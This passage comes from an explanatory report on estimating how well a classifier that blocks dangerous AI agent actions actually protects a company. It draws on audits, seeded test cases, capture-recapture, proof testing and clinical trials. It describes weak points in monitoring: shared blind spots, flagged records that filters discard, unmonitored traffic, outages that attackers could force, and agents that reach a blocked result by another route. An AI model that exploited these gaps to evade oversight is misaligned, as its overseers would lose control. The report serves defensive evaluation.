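One miss is also too few for a useful estimate of recall. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how online platforms could meet a European requirement to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Their keyword filter classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly because most were harmless, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They therefore recommend reporting precision and recall. To estimate a rare miss rate to within 20% of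 its true value, with 95% confidence, reviewers need a random sample that contains about 96 misses, which for the company means 24 million reviews.

The company can avoid much of this work if it knows roughly where the misses are. Suppose three of the four daily misses score just below the threshold, in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged actions. That group contains about 10,000 actions a day. Reviewing 10,000 actions from it over several weeks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

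As with importance sampling in simulations, reviewers who sample some groups more heavily than others have to weight the results. For each group, they calculate

estimated misses = actions in the group × misses found ÷ actions reviewed

and then add up the groups. The table shows a possible result for 30 days, with the true number of misses in the last column.

| Unflagged actions | Number | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses | True misses |
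|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 299,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 90 | 90 |
| All others | 29,581,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The classifier caught 480 dangerous actions in the same period, so its estimated recall is 480 ÷ (480 + 90), or 84%. This estimate is close to the truth, but the audit supports it only weakly. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 10,000 reviews of the second group is compatible with almost 8,900 misses there, which would put recall at about 5%. If reviewers had found one miss in that group, it would have counted as nearly 3,000 misses, and the estimate would have fallen to 14%.

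The 84% therefore depends on the assumption that few misses have low scores. The classifier's own scores cannot support that assumption, because the classifier gives low scores to dangerous actions it confidently mistakes for harmless ones. A second model's scores are a better way to choose where else to look.

Another group worth auditing is the actions that the first stage of a two-stage classifier flags and the second clears. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code on 52 real overeager actions, this group contained about three-fifths of the actions the classifier missed. Only about 8% of harmless actions fell into it. If the same pattern holds in use, reviewers who sample from this group will find misses about seven times as often as reviewers who sample from all the actions the classifier allowed.

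In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) measured how many reviews such methods save. They divided cases into groups and used importance sampling within each group to favor cases with suspicious scores. On one company's data, where the model was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 reviews chosen this way were about as informative as 3,200 random ones. The saving depends on the scores. On a small set of breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did no better than random sampling, although adding the groups helped. Even a sixfold saving would leave the company deploying the component with about 4 million reviews, because the component's miss rate is roughly a thousand times lower than the lowest error rate in these experiments.

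Audits are much more practical when misses are common. Wei and colleagues labeled 400 visible comments in each of six Reddit communities to see how many personal attacks the moderators had left up. In r/politics, 7% of the comments were attacks, so the moderators' recall was only about 10%, even if every comment they removed was an attack. For r/legaladvice, Wei and colleagues estimate a recall of 84%, with an interval of 81% to 86%. That interval looks too narrow, because the estimate comes from 6 attacks in 400 comments, which is compatible with a recall of roughly 70% to 93%.

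Reviewers' mistakes matter more as misses become rarer. If reviewers wrongly judge one harmless action in 10,000 to be dangerous, 750,000 reviews will produce about 75 false misses and 3 real ones. A second, more careful review of every supposed miss can remove most of the false ones, but it cannot recover dangerous actions that the first reviewer overlooked. If reviewers recognize only half of the dangerous actions they read, the audit will find half the misses in the sample, and the company can detect this only by mixing in known dangerous actions.

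### Why checking only flagged cases inflates recall

A company that does not audit will usually investigate its flags and hear about misses only when somebody complains. If users report one of the four daily misses, the company will know of that miss and the 16 dangerous actions the classifier caught, so it will calculate a recall of 16 out of 17, or 94%. If nobody complains, it will calculate 100%.

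Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only if a man's PSA level is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancers in men below it. The bias was once common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

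Checking flagged and unflagged cases by different standards also causes bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a scan for blood clots in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the standard test for clots. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. The company would introduce the same bias if it had experts examine every flagged action but assumed unflagged actions were harmless because no damage had appeared.

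*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the usual correction, which Begg and Greenes devised. Researchers find what proportion of the verified patients with a given test result have the disease, and apply that proportion to the unverified patients with the same result. The arithmetic is the same as for weighting an audit, and it works only if the verified patients are typical of the others. Suppose the company has investigated 1,000 unflagged actions because they looked odd to a developer, and one was dangerous. Applying that proportion to all 996,000 unflagged actions would give about 1,000 misses a day instead of 4, and a recall below 2%.

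The PSA paper concludes from simulations that the correction is also unreliable when researchers have found few missed cases. It is therefore unreliable for a company that has found one or two misses, however carefully the company chose its sample.

### Seeding test cases

With seeded test cases, the company doesn't have to search for misses because it already knows which actions are dangerous. If it places 10 a day among its agents' real actions for 30 days and the classifier catches 240 of the 300, measured recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 84% if the cases are independent. A similarly precise audit would take millions of reviews. But the seeded result applies only to the kinds of danger the company thought to include.

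Airports have long experience with this method. Security officers, or screeners, look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain how threat image projection tests them during ordinary work:

1. The system selects an image of a gun, bomb or knife from a library of earlier recordings.
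2. It chooses a position and angle for the object within the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag.
3. It merges the two images, adjusting the color and brightness where the threat overlaps other objects.
4. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat.
5. The system records the answer, and the screener learns whether it was correct.

The hit rate is the share of these fictional threats that a screener detects. It was 88% on average at the European airport in the study. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners with low hit rates for more training, and the screeners have to pass a test before returning to work. GAO's *Aviation Security* describes a similar system in the United States, where managers review the results every month and the target is secret.

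#### Realism

A hit rate measures screeners' recall on projected images, which may be easier to spot than real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the object looked out of place in the image or because they thought no terrorist would have put it there. One screener's example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share judged unrealistic was 65% when the system had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had used a suitcase or other bag.

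The researchers conclude that hit rates probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. The ratings suggest how large the effect could be. If screeners detected every unrealistic image, they would have to have detected 82% of the others to reach 88% overall:

(0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 = 0.82

So the images that screeners recognize as unrealistic can account for at most six percentage points. The images they judged realistic are a larger source of uncertainty. Screeners rarely see real explosives, so they may not know what a well-hidden bomb looks like. Repetition may add to the bias, since the airport's system projected each threat image an average of 376 times in a year.

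For the action classifier, seeded actions should look like plausible steps in the task, unlike the unrelated commands in Anthropic's test of 1,053 people. The company should replace the seeded actions regularly.

#### Frequency

People miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become more willing to assume a bag is safe. Threat image projection counteracts this by making apparent threats more common, and therefore changes the performance it measures. The hit rate is measured on screeners who expect frequent tests, so it would be too high for the same screeners if the tests stopped. While the tests continue, the extra alertness should also help them catch real threats, provided they are looking for weapons and not for flaws in the test images.

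Seeding more cases will not affect software that judges each action separately, but it might make the people who review the software's flags more alert. If the company seeded enough actions to add 40 flags a day, the share of flags that a reviewer should act on would rise from 0.4% to 1.4%. A reviewer who does well under those conditions might do worse once the seeding stops.

#### Where the test case enters

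Projected images test whether a screener recognizes a threat on the screen. They don't test how the machine produces the image or how somebody searches the bag afterward. To test more of the process, the US Transportation Security Administration sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items about 6,500 times a year. Its red teams also test the equipment. These tests are closer to a real attack, but they are expensive and can produce bad data. The agency found the pass rates from one of its covert programs unreliable, according to GAO, and some airports failed to report results on whether screeners could identify prohibited items.

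AI companies use seeded cases in a similar way. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis by the research organization GovAI, examines how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal AI agents. After an agent acts, a monitoring model reads the record and flags anything suspicious for people to review. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic records of harmful behavior. Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags these records. However, a later filter can discard a flagged record before anyone reads it, and Anthropic does not publish how many reach a reviewer.

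A monitoring process can detect a much smaller share of attacks than its monitor flags. If the company monitors 90% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks in that work, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 70% of the attacks they receive, then the whole process detects about 45% of attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). GovAI recommends that companies report each of these figures, along with how long detection takes.

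For its own classifier, the company should insert the seeded action where a real agent's action would enter, and follow it until somebody responds. It also has to make sure the action cannot run even if the classifier allows it, and keep a separate list of seeded cases so that nobody counts them as real incidents.

### Comparing two detectors

A second detector can reveal some of the first one's misses without anyone inventing test cases. Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from two lists. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, for instance, compared deaths in official records with deaths in church records. If *a* cases are on both lists, *b* are only on the first and *c* are only on the second, then

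cases missing from both = b × c ÷ a

The formula assumes that being on one list does not affect a case's chance of being on the other. If that holds, the second detector's catches are a fair sample of all dangerous actions, so the share that the first detector also caught estimates the first detector's recall.

In 30 days, the company's agents attempt 600 dangerous actions, and the classifier catches 480 of them. Suppose a second monitor, which records suspicious actions without blocking them, catches 300. If the two detectors' misses are unrelated, the classifier also catches 80% of those 300, or 240. The formula then gives the correct answer, as the first column of figures shows.

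| Dangerous actions in 30 days | Unrelated misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caught by both | 240 | 282 |
| Caught only by the classifier | 240 | 198 |
| Caught only by the second monitor | 60 | 18 |
| Missed by both, as estimated | 60 | 13 |
| Missed by both, in truth | 60 | 102 |
| Classifier's recall, as estimated | 80% | 94% |
| Classifier's recall, in truth | 80% | 80% |

The second column has the same number of dangerous actions and the same recall for each detector, but 200 of the 600 actions are subtle, and both detectors are bad at catching those. The classifier catches all 400 obvious actions and 40% of the subtle ones. The second monitor catches 67.5% of the obvious actions and 15% of the subtle ones. Since most of the actions the second monitor catches are obvious, the classifier catches nearly all of them too. The estimated number of actions that both miss therefore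 falls to 13, although the true number is 102.

A model and the people who supervise it could also share a blind spot like this. GovAI notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently. This makes *c* zero in the formula, so the estimated number of misses is also zero. As GovAI points out, this result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

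The same problem occurs when one list helps to create the other. *Legionnaires' disease* examines how completely Belgian doctors and laboratories reported the illness in 2012. The microbiologists who supplied the second list also had a legal duty to report cases to the first, and the researchers warn that this probably made reporting look more complete than it was. The company would have the same problem if its second monitor could see the classifier's decisions.

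Detectors can also overlap less than chance would predict, which makes the estimate of misses too high. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three sources of breast cancer cases in pairs and estimated totals of 958, 814 and 766. The researchers used the third source to check the pair that had given 958, and found that those two shared too few cases. After combining that pair into one source, they estimated a total of 803. They could not have made this check with only two sources. A third detector would let the company make the same check, although it would not reveal a blind spot that all three share.

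The second detector also has to find enough dangerous actions to give a precise estimate of the classifier's recall. If it finds only five and the classifier caught four of them, the estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%.

The company would do best to choose a second detector that works differently from the classifier. The classifier evaluates the text of an action, so the second detector could rely on the action's effects, such as records of developers restoring deleted files or of unusual amounts of data leaving the network. Even if the company does not trust the formula, the actions that only the second detector caught are confirmed misses. In the example with a shared blind spot there are 18 of them, so recall is at most 480 ÷ 498, or 96%.

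### Periodic tests of dormant equipment

A shutdown valve in a chemical plant can stay open for years before an emergency requires it to close. If it has rusted in place, nobody may know until then. Engineers therefore test such safety equipment at regular intervals, which they call proof testing.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of r per hour, and a test every T hours reveals any fault so that workers can repair it at once. On average, a fault will have existed for half the interval before the test, so the probability that the valve is out of order when an emergency comes is about r × T ÷ 2, as long as r × T is small.

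A full test of a valve may require shutting down the plant, which is expensive and carries risks of its own. Many plants add a partial test, in which the valve moves perhaps a fifth of the way and returns. This shows that it is not stuck, but not that it would close completely. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give the average probability of failure when a partial test reveals a share C of faults every T1 hours and a full test reveals the rest every T2 hours:

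average failure probability ≈ r × [C × T1 ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × T2 ÷ 2]

If r is one in a million per hour, C is 70%, and the tests take place every year (8,760 hours) and every ten years (87,600 hours), the result is:

0.000001 × [0.7 × 4,380 + 0.3 × 43,800] = 0.0031 + 0.0131 = 1.6%

About four-fifths of the risk comes from the 30% of faults that the yearly partial test cannot reveal. Doubling the frequency of this test would reduce the total risk only to 1.5%, whereas raising its coverage to 90% would reduce it to 0.8%. According to Control Global's *SIS*, the faults this test misses account for most of the risk once the time between full tests (T2) exceeds T1 × C ÷ (1 − C), where T1 is the time between partial tests and C is their coverage. That threshold is 2.3 years here.

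Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, warns in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that these calculations typically assume the test reveals every dangerous fault. In the example, that assumption would give a failure probability of 0.4%, almost four times too low.

The coverage figure therefore needs its own evidence. Rausand and Lundteigen suggest listing the ways the equipment can fail, multiplying each one's share of all faults by the chance that the test would reveal it, and adding the results. The company could do this for the faults that disable its classifier. Perhaps 60% of them disconnect the classifier completely, and 40% let one tool's actions bypass it. If the company sends a known dangerous command through one of its four tools every hour, the test will reveal all of the first kind and a quarter of the second, so C is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%.

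If such faults arise once a year on average and engineers check all four tools every three months, then by the formula an undiscovered fault is present 3.8% of the time, or about 14 days a year. Testing the same tool every minute would make almost no difference, but sending the command through all four tools every hour would nearly eliminate the problem. The test also has to run through to the final effect, since Wu's sabotage tests of individual rules could not reveal a fault in a later step.

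The comparison with valves works for outages because an outage lasts until somebody repairs it. Any suitable test during that time will reveal it, and after the repair the equipment is as good as new. A classifier's errors of judgment, however, depend on the action it is judging. It can block a command to delete a database and, a second later, allow an email that leaks its contents, although nothing has broken in between. Its misses therefore have no natural rate per hour, and passing the same hourly test a thousand times provides almost no evidence about other commands.

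A change to the model or its instructions falls between the two. It can make the classifier worse at recognizing leaks, and like a fault in a valve, the problem starts at a particular moment and lasts until somebody corrects it. But a test that uses only the deletion command will still pass. After each update, the company therefore needs to seed a varied set of dangerous actions as well as check that the classifier is still running.

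## Comparing outcomes with and without the component

The company cannot tell from even a good estimate of recall whether it suffers less harm with the classifier than without it. It can test this directly if the harm is common enough for a difference to show, if somebody records the harm whether or not the classifier flagged anything, and if a similar group works without the classifier.

Suppose the company gives the classifier to a randomly chosen half of its 200 developers, while the other half keep approving actions themselves. Each half's agents attempt 10 dangerous actions a day. If the classifier stops 80% of these and the developers stop 10%, then over 100 days the first group lets through 200 dangerous actions and the second lets through 900. If one in 50 of the actions let through causes damage that somebody records, the company will count about 4 incidents in the first group and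 18 in the second. Two equally good safeguards would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But if only one in 1,000 causes recorded damage, the company will most likely see at most one incident, which is too few to tell which safeguard is better.

Researchers plan such comparisons with a standard formula. If a share p₁ of people suffer the harm without the component and p₂ suffer it with the component, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

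people in each group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group to detect a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8%, and about 13,500 to detect a fall from 10% to 9%. When the harm is very rare, the sample needed becomes impractically large, as it did for deaths in self-driving cars.

### Forming a fair comparison group

| Design | Who goes without the component | What can bias the result |
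|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | People, teams or wards chosen by chance | People know which group they are in; the component's influence spreads to the other group |
| Staggered introduction | Those whose turn, set by chance, has not yet come | Anything else that changes over time |
| Before and after | The same people at an earlier date | Other changes made at the same time; a start prompted by an unusually bad period |
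| Users and non-users | Those who chose not to use it | Users may differ in skill, workload or caution |

Randomization protects against differences nobody has thought of, but the groups also have to stay separate. A nurse who learns from alerts about some patients may watch the others more closely, which would hide part of the alerts' benefit. Researchers therefore often randomize whole wards instead of individual patients. The company would do better to randomize whole projects, because an agent that deletes files can harm everyone who shares them. Assigning cases in groups reduces the effective sample size.

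Staggered introduction, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, suits managers who intend to install the component everywhere. All wards start without it and switch in random order. Suppose deaths on every ward fall from 4% to 3% during the year for unrelated reasons. Most of the patients treated with the component come from the later months, so the component will seem to save lives even if it does nothing. Analysts have to correct for this by comparing wards that have switched with wards that have not, within each month.

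### A trial of AI in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is among the largest randomized tests of a medical AI system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening program to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the standard method, or by one or two radiologists, with software determining the number and marking suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis, as summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

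| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The increase in detection is well supported, since its 95% interval runs from 9% to 51%. The saving in work is also large, about what one would expect if almost nine in ten mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two.

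The evidence that AI improved health is weaker. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse, and decided beforehand to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher, so the upper limit of 18% met their standard. However, Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, described the decreases as significant. If the true reduction is 12%, confirming it would take about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as in MASAI.

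The increase in recall from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation because the trial counted only known cancers. In the AI group, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening and 1.55 afterwards, a total of 7.95, compared with 6.76 in the two-radiologist group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumors, so some in the two-radiologist group probably remained undiagnosed and were not counted as misses. AI support increased the cancers found at screening by 1.4 per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2. Chance may explain part of that gap. The other extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and exposed women to unnecessary treatment.

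*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, from an expert panel, argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests real benefit. Their invasiveness does count against overdiagnosis, but small tumors that have not spread are expected both when screening catches a dangerous cancer early and when it finds a harmless one. The next rounds of screening could help settle this. If AI finds dangerous cancers early, the women screened with it should have fewer cancers left to find later. MASAI covered one round, and as Sánchez notes, its outcomes included neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis.

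A health service that is short of radiologists may not need the claim about health to adopt the method, because the method saves work and does not miss many more cancers. That argument does not apply in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to save. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines results from MASAI with those from a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and a Korean study that gave AI to radiologists reading alone. It calculates a 13% increase in detection but advises against using this figure, because the three studies addressed different questions.

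### Sepsis alerts, from prediction to survival

Research on sepsis alerts has mostly measured only their accuracy. Of 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three examined what happened to treatment or patients after a hospital started using the alert.

The accuracy studies were worth doing because they exposed a poor product, but they did not measure whether patients fared better. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sells the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the first version had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12% among admitted patients. When Wong and colleagues set the improved second version to catch 60% of cases, its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital system,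 before clinicians' orders showed that they suspected sepsis. Even so, a good score for whole hospital stays can hide poor performance on the ward. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

The best-known claim that an alert saves lives concerns the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), at hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins. Clinicians used it in more than 760,000 encounters, and Scientific American reported that the results suggested earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. The researchers compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts were not confirmed that quickly. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues,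 2025) points out that the study had no comparison group without TREWS. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly because the ward is well staffed that day or the patient's illness is easy to recognize, and either could improve survival without the software's help.

Before-and-after studies compare outcomes with the alert to an estimate of what would have happened without it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* examined five months of an alert called COMPOSER, during which 9.49% of patients with sepsis died in the hospital. A statistical model based on earlier months had projected 11.39%, so deaths were 17% lower than projected. The interval around the projection ran from 9.79% to 13.00%, so the reduction could be from 3% to 27%, and it would include the effect of anything else that changed in those months. Existing trends can also make a large difference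 to the result. In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, which used records of 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction was statistically significant in two of the three groups.

#### A staggered trial on 45 wards

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger test at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert was a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. It ran silently on all 45 wards at first, and the researchers then made it visible on five more wards at a time, in random order. The system also recorded silent alerts, so the researchers could compare how staff treated flagged patients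 with and without a visible alert. With a visible alert, patients were 30% more likely to get a test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and more than twice as likely to get intravenous fluids. Among all 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening (95% interval 7% to 23%).

The benefit appears only after adjustment. The raw death rates were 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without, according to an appraisal of the trial by Critical Care Reviews. The trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and patients in the screening group were about twice as likely to have COVID-19 on admission, so the researchers were right to adjust. But the benefit then depends on an estimate that the death rate would have been roughly 3.7% without the alert. According to the same appraisal, new kidney dialysis and *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics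 can bring on, were also more common with screening. False alarms can cause harm that a study would miss if it counted only sepsis deaths.

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a smaller randomized trial in which some doctors received paging alerts. Those doctors gave the full recommended treatment to 22.7% of patients, compared with 17.1% in the control group. Mortality was 8.4% in the alert group and 8.3% in the control group, but the trial was too small to tell whether the better care affected deaths.

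Pooling the studies gives larger estimated benefits, but it can also carry over their biases. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies, only six of them randomized, and found a 29% lower risk. It used the results of the non-randomized studies as a prior and updated it with the randomized results, so a bias shared by the 30 non-randomized studies would affect the final estimate.

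### Why an accurate alert may save few lives

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that a clinical AI system helps only by changing what people do, and that measures such as AUROC leave this out. After an alert flags a patient, much of its potential to improve survival can still be lost.

Take 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 100 would die without an alert, and an alert with a recall of 60%. The other figures are invented but not unreasonable:

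- The alert flags 600 of the patients.
- Staff have not yet started treating 40% of those, or 240.
- They act on the alert for 70% of those, or 168.
- Earlier treatment cuts these patients' risk of death from 10% to 8%, which saves about three lives.

Deaths fall by about 3% with the alert. With perfect recall, it would save between five and six lives, so improving the model would achieve less than you would expect from its accuracy figures. Persuading staff to act on every alert, or finding patients earlier, might help as much as improving the model.

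Confirming a 3% reduction in deaths would take about 120,000 sepsis patients in each group, so a trial with several hundred patients that finds no difference is poor evidence that an alert is useless. In this example, a 17% reduction would mean saving 17 of the 1,000 patients. Only about 17 of the 168 patients whose treatment changed would otherwise have died, so earlier treatment would have to save practically all 17. The true effect could be larger than in this example, for instance if the patients whom staff overlook are also the sickest, but a very large fall in deaths should make a reader look for other causes.

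The company needs to know what would have happened if its classifier had not blocked these actions. If developers would have restored most of the deleted files from backups within minutes, a classifier with 80% recall may prevent little lasting damage.

### Automatic emergency braking on the track and on the road

Laboratory estimates are easier to compare with outcomes for cars, because crashes are common and the police record many of them. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. On a test track, engineers drive toward a dummy car without braking and see whether the system stops in time. In tests that the American Automobile Association published in 2024, new cars avoided every collision at speeds up to 35 miles per hour, while cars from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%.

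Because crash records do not show how often drivers nearly hit someone, researchers commonly compare crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead, which the system should prevent, with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which it should not affect. If cars without the system have 100 of the first kind for every 100 of the second, and cars with it have 50 for every 100, researchers estimate a reduction of 50%. People who drive more have more of both kinds, so differences in mileage largely cancel out. Differences in caution do not cancel out, because careful drivers who choose safer cars would run into others less often even without the system. The method also exaggerates the benefit if sudden braking causes more cars to be hit from behind.

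The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, used this approach in 2025 and found 49% fewer such collisions with the system. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. So the newer cars did far better on the track but only slightly better on the road, although the model years in the two studies do not match exactly. The track tests covered moderate speeds, with a driver who did not react. Real collisions also happen at high speed, on wet roads and when another car cuts in, and in many near-collisions the driver would have braked without help. Counting crashes can also understate the benefit, since a collision still counts as a crash if the car slows from 50 to 15 miles per hour before impact. In a 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the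 system reduced these crashes by 50% and those with injuries by 56%.

For pedestrians, the track tests more accurately predicted where the system would fail than how much it would help overall. The American Automobile Association found in 2019 that the systems it tested were ineffective at night. Cicchino's crash data, published in 2022, showed about 27% fewer pedestrian collisions overall but no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights. The 2025 partnership study, which also counted other people outside vehicles, such as cyclists, found only a 9% reduction. Estimates from real crashes can differ when researchers choose different crashes and comparison groups.

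### How many medical devices have had such a test

Few medical AI devices have evidence of this kind. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. The search linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the others measured accuracy.

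The title claims slightly more than the method can support. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries of the devices, so they would have missed any trial without such a link, and they could not read every summary. They also classified each trial by its main outcome and did not compare these devices with ones that do not use AI. The true number is probably higher than three, but it would have to be dozens of times higher to change the conclusion much.

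Trials are lacking partly because they need so many participants. Even MASAI was too small to confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers, so a small company can't expect to confirm one before it sells its first product. Software also changes faster than trials finish, so the version tested may be out of date by the time the results arrive. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* calls conventional randomized trials ill-suited to such tools for this reason, and proposes designs that can adapt as the software changes. If the device works, waiting for a trial also delays the benefit to patients. Where doctors already know that early treatment helps, better detection is some evidence of better health.

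Abulibdeh and colleagues reply that the current rules give nobody a reason to find out. Most devices reach the American market through "substantial equivalence" to an earlier one, which may never have had a trial either. Insurers often pay for an authorized device whether or not it improves health, so a company that runs a trial takes on expense and the risk of a bad result for little return. Trials also don't have to be as slow as their critics suggest. The MASAI researchers enrolled 106,000 women in 20 months within an ordinary screening program. Arabi and colleagues planned to give every ward an alert and randomized only the order in which wards switched it on. This seems the better argument for any component whose owner plans to introduce it gradually anyway, including the company's classifier.

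Abulibdeh and colleagues propose letting devices onto the market after tests on recorded data and a study of at least 500 patients, then requiring an outcome trial with at least 2,000. The order is sensible, but 2,000 patients is too few. With 1,000 patients in each group and a death rate of 10%, researchers could reliably detect only a fall to about 6.5%, a larger drop than almost any alert could achieve. In breast screening, 2,000 women would have three or four interval cancers in total. It would make more sense to set the size of a trial by the number of outcomes. Detecting a 20% reduction in a rare outcome takes about 640 cases across the two groups, and the whole MASAI trial had about 175.

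## Combining the results and deciding whether to proceed

Few companies can wait for a large comparison of outcomes before deciding whether to rely on a component. The company with the action classifier will have separate figures from separate stages, and it can combine them into one estimate:

overall protection = coverage × uptime × recall × effective response

Overall protection is the share of all attempted dangerous actions that the company prevents. Each factor applies only to the actions that remain after the previous factor. Uptime is the share of dangerous actions reaching the classifier that arrive while it is working. Recall is the share of those that it flags. Effective response is the share of flagged dangerous actions that do no harm because the block holds and the agent does not reach the same result by another route.

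| Out of 1,000 dangerous actions | Share | Number left | Lost at this step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach the classifier | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Arrive while it is working | 99.5% | 896 | 4 |
| Get flagged | 80% | 716 | 180 |
| Do no harm after the flag | 90% | 645 | 71 |

Overall protection is 0.90 × 0.995 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 64%. Perfect uptime would add less than half a percentage point, while raising recall from 80% to 90% would add eight. Perfect recall would bring overall protection only to 81%.

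The estimate can be much too high if the company measures a factor on the wrong cases. For example, a dashboard might show that the classifier is running 99.5% of the time, but the estimate needs the share of dangerous actions that occur while it is running. If outages happen when many agents are active or when an attacker overloads the classifier, 20% of dangerous actions might occur during an outage, even with 99.5% uptime. Overall protection would then be 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 52%. If outages are random but recall in use is only half the test figure, overall protection would be 32%. With both problems, it would be 26%.

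Monitoring coverage has the same weakness. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents escapes monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups. If dangerous actions were 100 times as common in this unmonitored traffic as in the rest, up to about 9% of those actions would escape monitoring.

Multiplying measured rates is sound if each rate applies to the right cases. Calculating a single number for confidence in the whole argument is more doubtful. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any technique for doing this would give trustworthy results, because the techniques' proponents usually offer a plausible example instead of an experiment.

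### Failing open and failing closed

Uptime matters in the formula only if actions go ahead while the classifier is down (failing open). If the classifier fails closed, actions that need a check can't run until it recovers.

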